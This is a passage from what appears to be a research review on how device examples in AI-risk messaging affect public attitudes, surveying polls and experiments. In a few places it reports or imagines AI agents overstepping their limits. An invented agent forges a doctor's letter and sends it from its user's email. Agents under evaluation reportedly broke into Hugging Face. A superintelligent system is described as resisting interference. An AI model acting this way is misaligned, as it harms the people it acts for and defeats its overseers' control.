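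An invented case shows the difference from Alexa. Suppose a woman tells her agent to get a refund from an airline. A weak agent fills in the form incorrectly and gets nothing. A stronger one discovers that the airline pays out for medical emergencies, forges a doctor's letter and sends it from her email account. The harm comes from the agent's skill at doing what she asked, and it doesn't require a person to act on a suggestion, as someone would have had to pick up a coin in the Alexa case. The example is almost as familiar as a voice assistant, but it correctly shows how greater competence can lead to harm. It doesn't show an AI resisting correction, since she can presumably still disconnect the agent from her email.

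The 2026 breach of Hugging Face, by agents that OpenAI was evaluating, shows that the effect occurs in practice. It removes the mismatch in cause, because the problem Bengio described was a misaligned goal rather than a lack of skill. It also removes the mismatch in competence, because less capable agents would probably have failed to break into another company's systems. The mismatch in scale is smaller, since the agents affected a company outside the one testing them, but the breach was still very far from endangering all of society.

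The other two mismatches remain, because the break-in does not show that the agents would have resisted being switched off or that the damage could not be repaired. The incident is also less familiar than a car crash. Most people have never used Hugging Face or seen a company test an AI agent, so a campaigner would have to explain both before using the example. A consumer agent needs less explanation, but how the public reacts to warnings about agents is a separate question from how well agents fit the argument.

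## What people have in mind when they hear the word AI

People already have some idea of AI before a campaigner mentions a self-driving car. A device example builds on that idea if they already think of devices, but introduces a different one if they think of chatbots or film robots. Researchers have used open questions, lists of products and long interviews to study these ideas. None of the studies below tested a warning about advanced AI, so they show what people associate with AI but not how a device example in such a warning would affect them.

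### From robots to chatbots

The most recent evidence comes from Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026). In February, Pew asked 5,119 US adults for the first type of AI that came to mind, and 29% named chatbots, in general or by brand. Another 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*, and 7% mentioned images and videos.

Almost nobody surveyed by Pew Research Center (2026) named the devices commonly used as examples of AI. Two percent named virtual assistants, and less than 0.5% named driverless cars. Yet 35% of the same sample had a smart speaker, such as an Amazon Echo, so nearly all of those owners must have thought of something else first. They may still regard the speaker as AI, because the question asked only for the first thing that came to mind.

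AI agents also came in below 0.5%, but Pew asked months before Meta's personal agent attracted millions of users.

*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) reports a March 2020 survey that asked 1,936 US adults for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. Robots were the most common answer, coming up in 554 responses (29%), while computers came up in 245. Only 45 people mentioned Alexa, 30 Siri and 22 self-driving vehicles.

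The two surveys don't give an exact measure of change. Pew asked for a "type" of AI, which prompts people to name a product, while Brewer and colleagues asked for a "thing", and the two teams sorted the answers differently. But the rise in mentions of chatbots is too large to be explained by wording, since ChatGPT did not exist in 2020. Cars and voice assistants were rare answers in both surveys.

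Devices do feature prominently in one study from 2020, *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (Conklin, L'Hôte and colleagues, 2021). The researchers, from the FrameWorks Institute, a non-profit that studies how to communicate about social issues, drew on 25 two-hour interviews with members of the American public. Interviewees used "AI" to mean almost any impressive new technology, and they associated technology with devices. They therefore counted "smart" gadgets such as Fitbit watches and blood glucose monitors as AI, whether or not the gadgets relied on it. Alexa and Fitbit came to mind more readily than robots taking over the world.

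That is hard to reconcile with the survey from seven months earlier, in which 203 people mentioned science fiction and fewer than 100 mentioned Alexa, Siri or self-driving vehicles. The interview method may explain the difference. The interviews covered technology and computers as well as AI (FrameWorks Institute, 2021, methods supplement), and talk of computers could easily have made people think of gadgets. The interviewees were also unusually well educated, as all but one of the 25 had schooling beyond high school.

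FrameWorks acknowledges that 25 people are too few to represent the country statistically. It designed the two-hour interviews to find patterns of reasoning that many people share, and they are a good way to do that. The survey is the better guide to how many people think of Alexa first, and it suggests that few did even in 2020.

### Which products people recognise as AI

People can consider a product AI even if it isn't the first one they think of. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, tested this by giving 2,000 US adults a list of ten technologies. They asked each person which of the technologies used artificial intelligence, automation, machine learning or robotics, choosing one of the four terms at random for each person. People could tick as many technologies as they liked. About 500 people answered each version, and the table shows the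 percentage who ticked each item.

| Technology | AI | Automation | Machine learning | Robotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social robots | 64 | 64 | 59 | 62 |
| Virtual assistants | 63 | 67 | 59 | 45 |
| Driverless cars and trucks | 56 | 68 | 53 | 60 |
| Smart speakers | 55 | 61 | 47 | 36 |
| Drones without a human controller | 53 | 65 | 49 | 58 |
| Industrial robots | 40 | 65 | 37 | 68 |
| Facebook photo tagging | 36 | 44 | 35 | 21 |
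| Google Search | 36 | 52 | 45 | 22 |
| Google Translate | 29 | 45 | 33 | 20 |
| Netflix or Amazon recommendations | 28 | 45 | 38 | 18 |

Zhang and Dafoe tested each technology separately and found that the word used in the question changed people's answers for all of them except social robots. For example, people associated driverless cars more with automation than with AI.

The figures probably understate what people knew. Nearly a third of those asked about robotics did not tick industrial robots, even though the name includes the word "robots". Zhang and Dafoe found that people who seemed inattentive, judging by how long they took to complete the survey, ticked fewer items. Some of the 44% who did not tick driverless cars as AI may have just been hurrying.

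These results predate ChatGPT and are out of date, but they show that most Americans already recognised the two standard device examples as AI. They were much less likely to recognise as AI the software they used every day to search, translate and choose films.

Conklin and colleagues found the same gap in their interviews, where people rarely thought of Google's search engine or the algorithms that select posts on social media. They explain it by the *AI effect*, in which people stop thinking of a technology as AI once it becomes familiar. They credit this idea to Pamela McCorduck's 1979 book *Machines Who Think*. For instance, chess-playing computers once seemed a clear case of machine intelligence, but people now see them as ordinary phone games.

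The AI effect is a claim about change over time, so a test of it should ask about the same product before and after it becomes ordinary, which neither study did. Familiarity also doesn't fit all the results, because millions of people were already using virtual assistants when 63% of Zhang and Dafoe's respondents ticked them as AI. Visibility may explain the pattern better, since a voice assistant answers when someone speaks to it, while a search engine's algorithm works out of sight. Chatbots are also hard to square with the AI effect, because 49% of Americans used them by February 2026 and they were still the most common answer to Pew's question.

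If the AI effect holds for self-driving cars, people will come to think of a driverless taxi as just a taxi and see its crashes as news about road safety rather than AI.

### How people expect AI to cause harm

The first product people name is weak evidence of how they think AI goes wrong. Conklin and colleagues found that their interviewees knew AI could make mistakes, even fatal ones, but attributed nearly all of its harms to "glitches and inaccuracies". The interviewees saw these as exceptions in a technology they considered generally more accurate and less biased than people.

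This matters for the redirection claim because many listeners may already think of AI risk as a product fault. If they do, a campaigner's story about a car that fails to detect a pedestrian would reinforce that idea rather than introduce it. However, the interviews were about AI in policing, child welfare and health care, and people may reason differently about advanced AI.

The same interviewees also assumed that AI would keep getting better, which is closer to the idea of loss of control. Some reasoned that it would eventually surpass and replace people. Conklin and colleagues traced fears of a robot takeover to this belief in growing capability. A device example could bring to mind either glitches or growing capability, depending on whether the campaigner talks about the car's crash or its ability to drive itself.

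FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) sorts public thinking into four "mindsets", or patterns of thought that people take for granted. It draws on the 2020 interviews and on later research, conducted between 2022 and 2024 according to the institute's methods supplement. FrameWorks does not estimate how common each mindset is, and it assumes that everyone holds several, including some that conflict.

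In *AI as innovation*, technology is a tool for making life easier, so its harms are hard to notice. In *AI versus humans*, machines and people are rivals, and the worry is that AI will take jobs or make people lazier and less capable of relationships.

*AI as a consumer product* is probably the most relevant mindset for device examples. People with this mindset see AI as something to buy, so the obvious injustice is that some can't afford it. The 2020 interviewees described AI both as a luxury for the rich and as a cheap substitute for human care that the poor would have to accept. Self-driving cars and voice assistants are consumer products, and a shopper can respond to a dangerous one by waiting for a better model, but waiting doesn't protect people from a system that endangers those who never bought it. FrameWorks advises campaigners to make clear that they mean AI technology, "not a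 household device that uses AI", although its own concern is inequality.

The last mindset is *bad actors, not rigged systems*. People who think this way see technology as objective and well meant, so when it does harm, they assume somebody misused it. They would blame the Tempe crash on the operator who was watching television and overlook Uber's software and management. Loss of control is even harder to explain this way, because it could happen even if everyone who built and used the system meant well.

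FrameWorks describes these mindsets because it wants the public to see how AI reproduces social bias, and it regards fear of an AI takeover as a misconception that hinders this. Someone who takes the risk of losing control of AI seriously could accept its account of how people think without agreeing about which of their beliefs are mistaken.

Brewer and colleagues sorted the answers to their 2020 question by the story people told about AI. In 172 answers (9%), people described *social progress*, in which AI solves problems or improves life. Another 260 (13%) fit *Pandora's box*, in which AI causes harm that nobody can contain. Of the Pandora's box answers, only 56, about 3% of the whole sample, mentioned AI taking over or ending the world, while 39 mentioned surveillance and 38 mentioned job losses.

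People who volunteered ideas about social progress supported AI more, by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, after the researchers adjusted for differences such as education, politics and news habits. Those who volunteered the idea of a Pandora's box supported it less, by 0.26 points. Mentioning science fiction made no significant difference, so people who associate AI with the Terminator do not necessarily oppose it.

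Metaphors are another guide to what people expect of AI. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected comparisons from the public, and common ones included a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a robot (8%) and a genie (4%). A tool does harm when it breaks or someone misuses it, but a genie in a folk tale can work perfectly and still leave the wisher worse off, as happens to the passenger in the Future of Life Institute's parable of the obedient car. A reader who thinks of AI as a genie might grasp that parable at once, while one who thinks of it as a calculator might think the car needs repair.

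### Specific uses and AI in general

In *Are the robots taking over?*, Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024) argue that people tend to view specific applications of AI favourably but fear general-purpose AI. If they are right, using a device as an example could make an audience less worried by replacing a vague, threatening idea with a useful product.

They suggest several reasons. A general system has no defined purpose, so people can't easily tell what it will do or who would be responsible for any damage it caused. Specific uses often take place in familiar, trusted settings, such as hospitals and schools. The possible scale of harm also differs, since a credit-scoring program judges one applicant at a time but a single deepfake can reach millions of people.

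The evidence for the contrast is thin. Hilliard and colleagues collected no new data, and they present much of the explanation as a proposal. Their main figures are from a survey in which 68% of physicians were excited about AI in health care and 31% had used it in caring for patients. Physicians are not the general public, and the paper gives no figure for what the same physicians thought of AI in general. Some of the paper's own cases are evidence against the contrast. For example, Amazon's hiring tool had one specific job, but it still hurt AI's reputation because it discriminated against women.

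Hilliard and Kazim were also working for Holistic AI, a company that sells software for managing AI risks, and their paper is meant to reduce the public's sense of threat. These are reasons to want better data, though not to dismiss the argument.

The FrameWorks interviews suggest that people's reactions to AI depend more on what it is used for than on whether that use is specific. People welcomed AI surveillance that would catch criminals and child abusers, but found the idea of robots looking after children absurd.

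Zhang and Dafoe's survey comes closer to a direct comparison. It described AI to all 2,000 respondents using five current applications, such as translating languages or blocking spam, and asked whether they supported its development. It also asked about "high-level machine intelligence", a future AI that could do almost all economically useful tasks better than a typical person. Support was 0.24 points lower for the future system on a five-point scale. This fits the argument, but the future system was both far more powerful and more general, and either difference could explain the drop. All respondents had also read the everyday examples, so there was no comparison group that hadn't seen them.

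Even if Hilliard and colleagues are right, their argument applies best to products that people see as beneficial. A scan that finds a tumour early might well reassure an audience. But campaigners who use self-driving cars as an example often choose a crash, and a specific application that has killed someone is unlikely to be reassuring.

### From association to effect

These results, including the 29% figure, support conflicting advice about which examples to use. One campaigner could read Pew's survey and decide to talk about chatbots because people already think of them. Another could decide to talk about cars because an audience that already has chatbots in mind would learn more from hearing about a machine that can physically hurt people.

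The link between associations and attitudes doesn't show that associations shape attitudes. People who think of Pandora's box may come to oppose AI as a result, or they may think of it because they already opposed AI. Brewer and colleagues interviewed 1,205 of their respondents again about six months later, which could have helped to distinguish these explanations. However, they used the second round to study the effects of news, science fiction and conversation, and did not test whether people's first thoughts about AI predicted a later change in attitude.

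Another of Zhang and Dafoe's experiments shows that people can associate different products with two terms and still hold similar opinions about them. In the earlier experiment, people associated industrial robots with "robotics" more often than with "AI" (68% versus 40%). In this one, people were randomly assigned to judge whether "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" required careful management. Agreement was 84% for AI, 82% for robots and 82% for both together, differences small enough to be due to chance. Such high agreement in every group left little room for a difference, and the statement was too mild to reveal much about fear of advanced AI.

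A better test would first ask people what AI brings to mind, then randomly assign them a warning that mentions a chatbot, a self-driving car or no product. Researchers could then see whether the car example has a different effect on people who thought of ChatGPT than on people who thought of the Terminator.

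## Experiments that show people everyday uses of AI

The experiments below varied pictures of voice assistants, messages about spam filters or the length of a description, and most measured something other than concern about advanced AI. None gave two groups the same warning about advanced AI and added a device example for only one group. They still come closer to testing the effect of such an example than opinion surveys do, because most randomly assigned what participants saw.

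### Pictures of Alexa and Siri

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested pictures of devices in a March 2020 national survey of 1,936 US adults, the same survey that asked what first came to mind about AI. Everyone read a short definition of AI as the ability of machines to think and make decisions much as people do. The researchers randomly varied the accompanying text and picture.

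Some people read that AI "can make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems". Others read that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Some read both sentences, and some read neither. Of the participants, 453 saw pictures of an Amazon Echo Dot and the Siri logo, 474 saw two real personal robots, 548 saw menacing film AIs such as the Terminator, and 461 saw no picture.

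Participants then said how much they supported developing AI, funding AI research with public money, and banning AI altogether. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4, where 4 meant the most support for AI.

Average support was 2.59 with the hopeful sentence, 2.41 with the warning, 2.55 with both and 2.50 with neither. The only statistically significant difference among these was between the hopeful sentence and the warning, and it was small (0.17 standard deviations, by the paper's calculation). The pictures had no significant effect of their own (p = 0.25) and accounted for about 0.2% of the variation in support.

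The pictures did change the sentences' effect on support, although this change was also small. Support was highest (2.70) among people who read the hopeful sentence and saw Alexa and Siri, and lowest (2.22) among those who read the warning and saw the film AIs. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that a text and a picture reinforce each other when they carry the same message. If so, a picture of an Echo Dot would add little to a warning about the end of humanity, and might weaken it.

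The experiment included that combination, which is its closest match to a device example in an extinction warning. But the paper shows the combination's average only in a graph and reports no test comparing it with the same warning without a picture. Such a test would have been weak anyway, since each of the 16 combinations had only about 121 people.

The experiment also measured support for AI in general. A person who had become worried about losing control of advanced AI might oppose its development but want more public money for safety research, and these answers would partly cancel out in the score. Participants received no explanation of how a kitchen speaker relates to human extinction. Campaigners would normally use the speaker to make an argument, so the result is better evidence about how to illustrate a leaflet than about how to write one.

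### Studies in which everyone saw the devices

One experiment did measure how worried people were that AI could threaten the existence of the human race, but every version of it included gadgets. For the master's thesis *From Skynet to Siri*, Obozintsev (2018) edited a *New York Times* article about devices that might one day read their owners' emotions. The article opens with two women shouting at an iPhone's navigation system, then describes a games console that tracks a player's heartbeat.

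All four versions kept this material. One added benefits, such as better medical treatment, and another added dangers, such as an insurer raising fees for customers who seem depressed. A third added both, and the fourth added neither. In March 2018, 176 students at the University of Delaware each read one version.

The additions did not significantly change the students' worry about human existence, how safe they thought AI was, or whether they agreed that machines may become smart enough to control humans. The only significant result was that reading about benefits and dangers together made students more hopeful and enthusiastic (p = 0.03). With three tests on each of 12 outcomes, one or two such results would be likely by chance.

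Asked what came to mind when they heard or read about AI, most students described a possible threat to humanity, whichever version of the article they had read. Students who had just read about phones and games consoles still gave answers such as "Robot apocalypse" and "The Terminator".

This is weak evidence against redirection. The study had no comparison group that read nothing about gadgets, so we can't tell whether even more students would have mentioned a takeover if they hadn't been given the article. The students had also just rated how worried and afraid they felt, which may have made them think of threats, and Obozintsev did not check whether they had read the article. The gadgets in it weren't faulty, and an article about a fatal crash might have had a different effect.

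Survey researchers sometimes use devices as examples to keep people thinking about existing technology, which is the opposite of a campaigner's purpose. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a study based on two surveys, gave respondents an introduction that listed Alexa, Siri and self-driving cars as examples of AI and told them to leave out "unrealistic systems that surpass human intelligence", such as Skynet. The researchers assumed that the introduction had worked.

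If they were right, a campaigner who opens with the same list could steer readers away from advanced AI before the warning begins. However, the survey told people what to ignore, which a campaign text would not do. The study had no group without the introduction, so it can't show whether the examples alone would have had this effect.

The survey of 2,000 Americans that described AI through everyday applications had the same limitation. But another part of the survey, reported in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019), accidentally tested self-driving cars as an example of AI. Each person rated five problems, drawn at random from a list of 13 and shown in random order. The list included the safety of self-driving vehicles and "value alignment", the fear that more advanced AI might unintentionally act against its users' values, for example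 by physically harming people.

About 128 people should, by chance, have read about the vehicles before they rated value alignment. A researcher could compare their ratings with those of the other roughly 641 people who rated value alignment, which would show whether thinking about cars made value alignment seem more or less important. Zhang and Dafoe instead compared the ratings of different problems and the answers of different social groups.

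In their comparison, people put the two problems in the same middle group for likelihood and importance. They rated critical failures of AI, which the survey said could kill 10% or more of humanity, as about five percentage points less likely still. People also rated these failures as slightly less important than value alignment, although the harm would be far greater. Zhang and Dafoe interpret this to mean that people gave less weight to dangers they thought unlikely. This complicates using importance ratings to measure the effect of a device example, because a higher rating could mean that people find the danger either more likely or worse.

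### Written examples and the level of concern

The FrameWorks Institute, the non-profit that described the public's mindsets about AI, did compare everyday examples with no examples. It ran three waves of survey experiments on 7,867 US adults between July 2022 and March 2023. The first wave (1,557 people) tested definitions and metaphors, and the second (2,931) mainly tested appeals to responsibility and to values such as fairness. The third (3,379) tested 14 messages, three of which began with everyday uses of AI.

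Those three messages described AI as a process that finds patterns in large amounts of data and has become a regular part of life. They mentioned software that sorts spam, warns people of possible bank fraud and recommends films or songs, as well as predictions about health, traffic and crime. The shortest message went straight from these uses to the need to make sure AI doesn't cause harm. Between those two parts, the second message explained how biased data can hurt Black, Brown and low-income communities. The third included that explanation and a passage on ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E.

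People had to keep their message on the screen for at least 30 seconds, while a control group went straight to the questions. The questions covered bias in AI, support for regulation, confidence that society could reduce the bias, and misconceptions about AI. One was whether reducing AI's potential harms should be an urgent government priority, which comes close to measuring salience. None were about catastrophe or loss of control.

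The institute's published graphs give no results for any of the three everyday messages, though they do for other messages in the same wave. For instance, two messages about the people who build and run AI reduced agreement that AI doesn't need humans by 4.4% and 6.2% compared with the control group. The graphs support the institute's recommendations, which it doesn't usually base on effects that aren't statistically significant. The results for the everyday messages are therefore most likely missing because those messages did little for the outcomes the institute cared about, but they could also have had an effect it did not want.

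Even a full set of results would need careful reading, because testing 14 messages on at least five sets of questions meant making 70 or more comparisons with the control group. Three or four of those would probably reach significance by chance.

Travis M.'s *Study Report* does give a result for concern. It describes a later experiment, run in October 2025 by Clearer Thinking, an organisation that makes tools for better reasoning. Clearer Thinking asked 403 people in the US to rate their concern about 16 AI issues from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). It randomly assigned 200 of them to see a one-sentence definition of each issue, and the other 203 to see the same sentence followed by a longer description with examples.

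Average concern was 0.14 points higher among people who saw the longer descriptions, but the difference was not statistically significant. Travis M. concludes that the extra information made no difference, which is too strong a claim for a study of this size. The spread of the scores suggests a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, so the result is compatible with anything from a very slight fall in concern to a rise of about 0.3 points.

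The report compares the two groups only on their average across all 16 issues, so it doesn't show which risks, if any, the examples made more worrying. This matters because the descriptions were so different. The one about AI gradually taking control of decisions used familiar products, including the software that chooses what people watch next on YouTube and TikTok. The one about superintelligence mentioned no devices. Readers were asked to imagine a billion AIs, each smarter than any human, and the description explained why a system told to make as much money as possible would try to stop anyone from interfering.

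Separate results for these two issues would be very useful. If the YouTube examples had raised concern about ceding control, that would support using familiar products. If they had lowered it, perhaps because a video app seems harmless, an average that also included deepfakes, scams and autonomous weapons could hide the drop. In both groups combined, misinformation ranked first in concern among the 16 issues, ceding control seventh and superintelligence thirteenth.

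The longer descriptions contained arguments and background as well as examples. A difference between the groups could have come from any of these, or just from spending more time on each issue.

The newest experiment has a better measure of concern about loss of control. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans online between January and May 2026 and analysed the answers of 815 who passed a reading test. Of these, 381 read about recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films on Netflix and products on Amazon, and 337 read about large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Before and after reading, people said how much they agreed with statements about loss of control, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI.

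The researchers tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as by saying that a model "thinks", affects readers' answers. Half of the readers in each group read a version with humanlike wording, and the other half read one without it. The wording made little or no difference to most answers. On concern about loss of control, the evidence favoured no effect for texts about recommendation systems and was inconclusive for texts about language models.

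A campaigner would instead want to compare everyone who read about recommendation systems with everyone who read about language models. Random assignment makes that comparison possible, and Hou and colleagues have released the anonymous answers. The comparison would still not isolate the effect of familiarity, because the texts differed in other ways. For example, one text about language models said that nobody fully understands how they work.

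The other 97 participants read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. Afterwards they took a more negative view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence for both changes was very strong, but the evidence for a change in concern about loss of control was inconclusive. This may be partly because the statements about loss of control were different before and after reading, so a change in the answers could reflect a change in the statements. Even so, since explicit warnings produced no clear change on this measure, a brief mention of Netflix would be unlikely to produce one in a group of the same size.

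### How large an effect these experiments could detect

An experiment that finds no effect is informative only if it could have detected one. A common standard is 80% power, meaning that an effect of a given size would produce a statistically significant result in four out of five experiments. For two groups of sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂ and the usual 5% significance threshold, the smallest difference that meets this standard is about 2.8 × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) standard deviations.

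In the third FrameWorks wave, the 14 message groups and the control group would each have had about 225 people if they were equal in size. The formula then gives 2.8 × √(2/225), or about 0.26 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale where answers had a standard deviation of 20 points, that is about five points. Combining the three everyday messages into one group would lower the figure only to about 0.22, because the control group would stay the same size.

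The table applies the same formula to the other comparisons, including some that the researchers could have made but did not publish.

| Comparison | People in each group | Smallest difference reliably detected (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures of Alexa and Siri or no picture | 453 and 461 | 0.19 |
| Warning with Alexa and Siri or warning with no picture | About 121 each | 0.36 |
| Gadget article with or without added dangers | About 88 each | 0.42 |
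| Car safety before value alignment or not | About 128 and 641 | 0.27 |
| One everyday message or no message | About 225 each | 0.26 |
| Longer descriptions or short definitions | 203 and 200 | 0.28 |
| Recommendation systems or language models | 381 and 337 | 0.21 |

These figures are approximate. They also ignore the weighting that makes a survey sample match the population, which usually reduces power a little.

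The effect of a device example could easily be smaller than any of these effects. In the experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, a sentence warning that AI could end humanity lowered support for AI by about 0.1 standard deviations compared with no sentence, a difference that was not statistically significant. Adding the example of a car or a speaker to a warning is a smaller change than adding the warning itself. A study would need about 1,570 people in each of two groups to reliably detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations.

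These null results can't rule out a modest spillover or a modest drop in concern, but they make a large effect on general attitudes less likely, at least for pictures of voice assistants. They provide very little evidence about self-driving cars, because none of the researchers deliberately varied whether people read about one. The everyday products in the experiments were mostly harmless and worked well.

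### Examples that moved talk away from existential threat

FrameWorks gives the clearest report of redirection, but that report concerns definitions of AI and examples of how institutions use it, and its evidence comes mostly from conversations.

The institute first tested definitions of AI on 250 people. Participants defined AI in their own words and rated nine statements, such as "AI can develop a consciousness". After some unrelated questions, each person read one of five definitions and rated the statements again. All five described AI as a process that handles large amounts of data, and one added that it "does not have awareness or consciousness like humans do".

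After reading a definition, 21% said their understanding of AI had changed. Answers to the nine statements also moved in the direction that the FrameWorks Institute considers correct, and people focused less on AI as a conscious being. But everyone read a definition, so there was no comparison group to show how much answers would have changed just because people were answering a second time. People who had just read that AI isn't conscious would also naturally be less likely to talk about it as if it were.

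In August 2023 the institute held six two-hour online discussions with a total of 36 people. Participants discussed definitions, values and three examples of biased AI. In the first, a health insurer uses past spending to predict who needs care, which can deny extra care to Black patients. In the second, a police force uses old arrest records to decide where to send patrols. In the third, a child welfare agency's software may count a parent's use of disability services as a sign of risk to the child.

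According to the FrameWorks Institute, these examples moved the conversation from AI as an existential threat to how to prevent harm. Definitions had a similar effect in the discussions and in separate one-to-one interviews. Some participants had argued that AI thinks for itself and could take over, and they seemed reassured to read that it has no consciousness. They began to talk about AI as a technology that people can control.

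This is consistent with redirection, but the institute doesn't report how many of the 36 people talked about existential threat before or after the examples, and there was no comparison group that kept talking without them. People who have just received a text about health insurance will naturally talk about health insurance. If someone asked them a week later what worried them most about AI, they might give the same answer as before.

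The examples were not gadgets, either. Some texts in a later round of 50 interviews, in August 2024, mentioned "household devices", but in the same sentence as search engines, policing, health care and child welfare, so the interviews don't show what effect mentioning the devices had on its own.

The conversation did not turn to product faults either, as most of the psychological theories would predict for a car crash. The institute says that its examples made it harder for people to dismiss harm as a "glitch", because they showed how the harm was built into the technology. An example can evidently shift people's attention from loss of control to social injustice without first turning it to faulty products. The direction of the shift probably depends on the harm the example describes and the explanation that comes with it.

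### Why others would call this misleading

FrameWorks counts the change as a success because it aims to draw attention to social bias. It argues that people who expect machines to take over see AI as an outside force they can do nothing about. Once those fears are less prominent, people can discuss who builds AI, what data it uses and whom it harms.

That is a reasonable aim, and some of what people learned was accurate. Correcting someone's false belief that today's chatbots are conscious beings plotting against humanity is an improvement, even if it also makes her less afraid.

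Some participants concluded that AI can't take over because it isn't conscious. Researchers who worry about loss of control would object to this reasoning. They argue that a capable system with the wrong goal could be just as dangerous if it felt nothing. These participants had therefore replaced one mistaken belief with another.

The definition is also open to dispute. Describing AI as a process that finds patterns in data suits a spam filter, but it leaves out systems that make plans and act on them, such as the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026. FrameWorks acknowledges that its definition is incomplete and meant only as a starting point. But calling AI a technology that humans can control goes beyond a simple definition, because experts disagree about whether people will be able to control advanced AI.

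By the stricter test of whether a message creates a false belief, the reassurance about consciousness is a more serious problem than the change of subject. People who choose to talk about biased policing can still understand the case for worrying about loss of control, but they can't weigh that case properly if they think it depends on machines having feelings. FrameWorks asked people whether AI can develop a consciousness, but not whether an AI without one could still act against human interests. Asking both would have shown how many people drew the wrong conclusion.

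## Experiments on what people conclude from one AI system's mistake

Campaigners often choose a device as an example because it failed. The products in the experiments on everyday uses of AI mostly worked, so those results may not apply to a crash or a misheard request. Other researchers have studied failure directly by showing people one system's mistake and asking what they expect from that system or from others.

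People who see an AI system make a mistake may decide that they can't trust AI in general, a form of spillover. They may also decide that AI is weak, which could make a warning about advanced AI harder to believe. The studies below measured expected errors, willingness to use a product or expectations of bad behaviour. None measured concern about loss of control, so any conclusion about it is an inference.

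### From one algorithm to another

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, found that people generalise an algorithm's failure more broadly than a person's. They ran 13 preregistered studies, mostly about government benefits, with 3,724 participants.

In one study, 502 people read that between 35% and 40% of unemployment benefit calculations in the US are inaccurate. Half then read that Michigan had used an algorithm for these calculations and that most of its results were wrong. The other half read the same story about a person. Participants then rated how likely a different algorithm, or a different person, was to make wrong calculations in Arkansas, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The average was 5.44 for the second algorithm and 4.77 for the second person, a gap of about half a standard deviation.

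Longoni and colleagues explain the gap by people's tendency to see members of an *outgroup*, a group they don't belong to, as more alike than members of their own group. In a separate check, 300 people rated how far they belonged to the same group as various human and algorithmic decision-makers. The average rating was 5.34 for the humans and 1.86 for the algorithms. Participants in the Michigan study also rated algorithms doing this kind of work as more alike (5.60) than people doing it (4.46). Those who did well on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms showed the same gap in expected errors as those who did badly.

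Participants rated this similarity after predicting the errors, so they may have been justifying a prediction they had already made. An experiment with 403 people is better evidence, because it changed how similar the algorithms seemed. Some participants read that states hire different contractors and that their algorithms have very little in common. This reduced the number of errors expected of the second algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64, which was not significantly different from the 4.45 expected of a person.

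Human oversight also removed the effect. In a study of 304 people, participants rated a second algorithm 5.39 if it would make the final decision and 4.30 if it would only assist a person who made it. They rated a person working alone 4.60. People evidently find a human supervisor reassuring, but supervision can fail, as it did in the Tempe crash, when the supervisor was watching television. The dispute about loss of control is over whether supervision would still work.

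Everyone in these experiments read about a failure, so the results don't show how much reading about one raised expectations of error. The second algorithm also did the same job as the first, but in another state. A self-driving car and advanced AI are much less alike, and people may see as little in common between them as between the contractors' algorithms.

In *One Bad Apple*, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) studied whether distrust of one algorithm extends to unrelated ones. People who had seen one algorithm perform badly became less willing to use others, according to a summary in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026). This reluctance does not necessarily mean they found the algorithms threatening, since people can also refuse to use a product because it seems useless.

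### What people infer from an easy mistake

A student who can't add 7 and 5 probably can't do calculus either. Failing an easy question is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one, and passing a hard question is stronger evidence of high ability than passing an easy one. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people judge AI in the same way, even when the tasks that are easy for people differ from those that are easy for AI.

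Researchers collected 414 school mathematics problems and measured the difficulty of each by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for the average person. It did about as well on the problems people found hard as on those they found easy, but participants expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and only 65% of the hardest.

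About 800 participants then saw ChatGPT succeed or fail at one problem, either easy or hard for people, and revised their estimate of its chances on a second problem, which was always hard. Based on the paper's figures, failing an easy problem lowered estimates by about 5 percentage points more than failing a hard one. Difficulty had a larger effect after successes, as solving a hard problem raised estimates by about 13 points more than solving an easy one.

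Dreyfuss and Raux found a similar pattern outside the laboratory, with a chatbot that answers parents' questions. They showed 905 current or expecting parents some of its real mistakes. The mistaken answers were all about equally useless, but some were mistakes a person might make and others were not. For example, a parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where to install one, which is a humanlike mistake, or advice on baby food, which is a stranger one. Afterwards, 49% of those who saw the more humanlike mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger ones. The stranger mistakes made parents less likely to choose the chatbot, even though most of its answers were very useful.

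The same reasoning could mislead someone who uses a voice assistant. Suppose a man asks for a fifteen-minute timer and the assistant sets one for fifty minutes. He thinks the AI behind it is equally likely to be strong or weak, and he has the following expectations of each.

| Invented figures | Strong AI | Weak AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gets a simple request right | 99% | 80% |
| Solves a hard scientific problem | 60% | 10% |

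Before the mistake, he gives the AI a 35% chance of solving the scientific problem, halfway between 60% for a strong AI and 10% for a weak one. A weak AI gets simple requests wrong 20 times as often as a strong one (20% against 1%), so after the mistake he thinks the odds are 20 to 1 that this AI is weak. The wrong timer lowers his estimate for the scientific problem to about 12%, whereas a failure at a different scientific problem would have lowered it only to about 25%.

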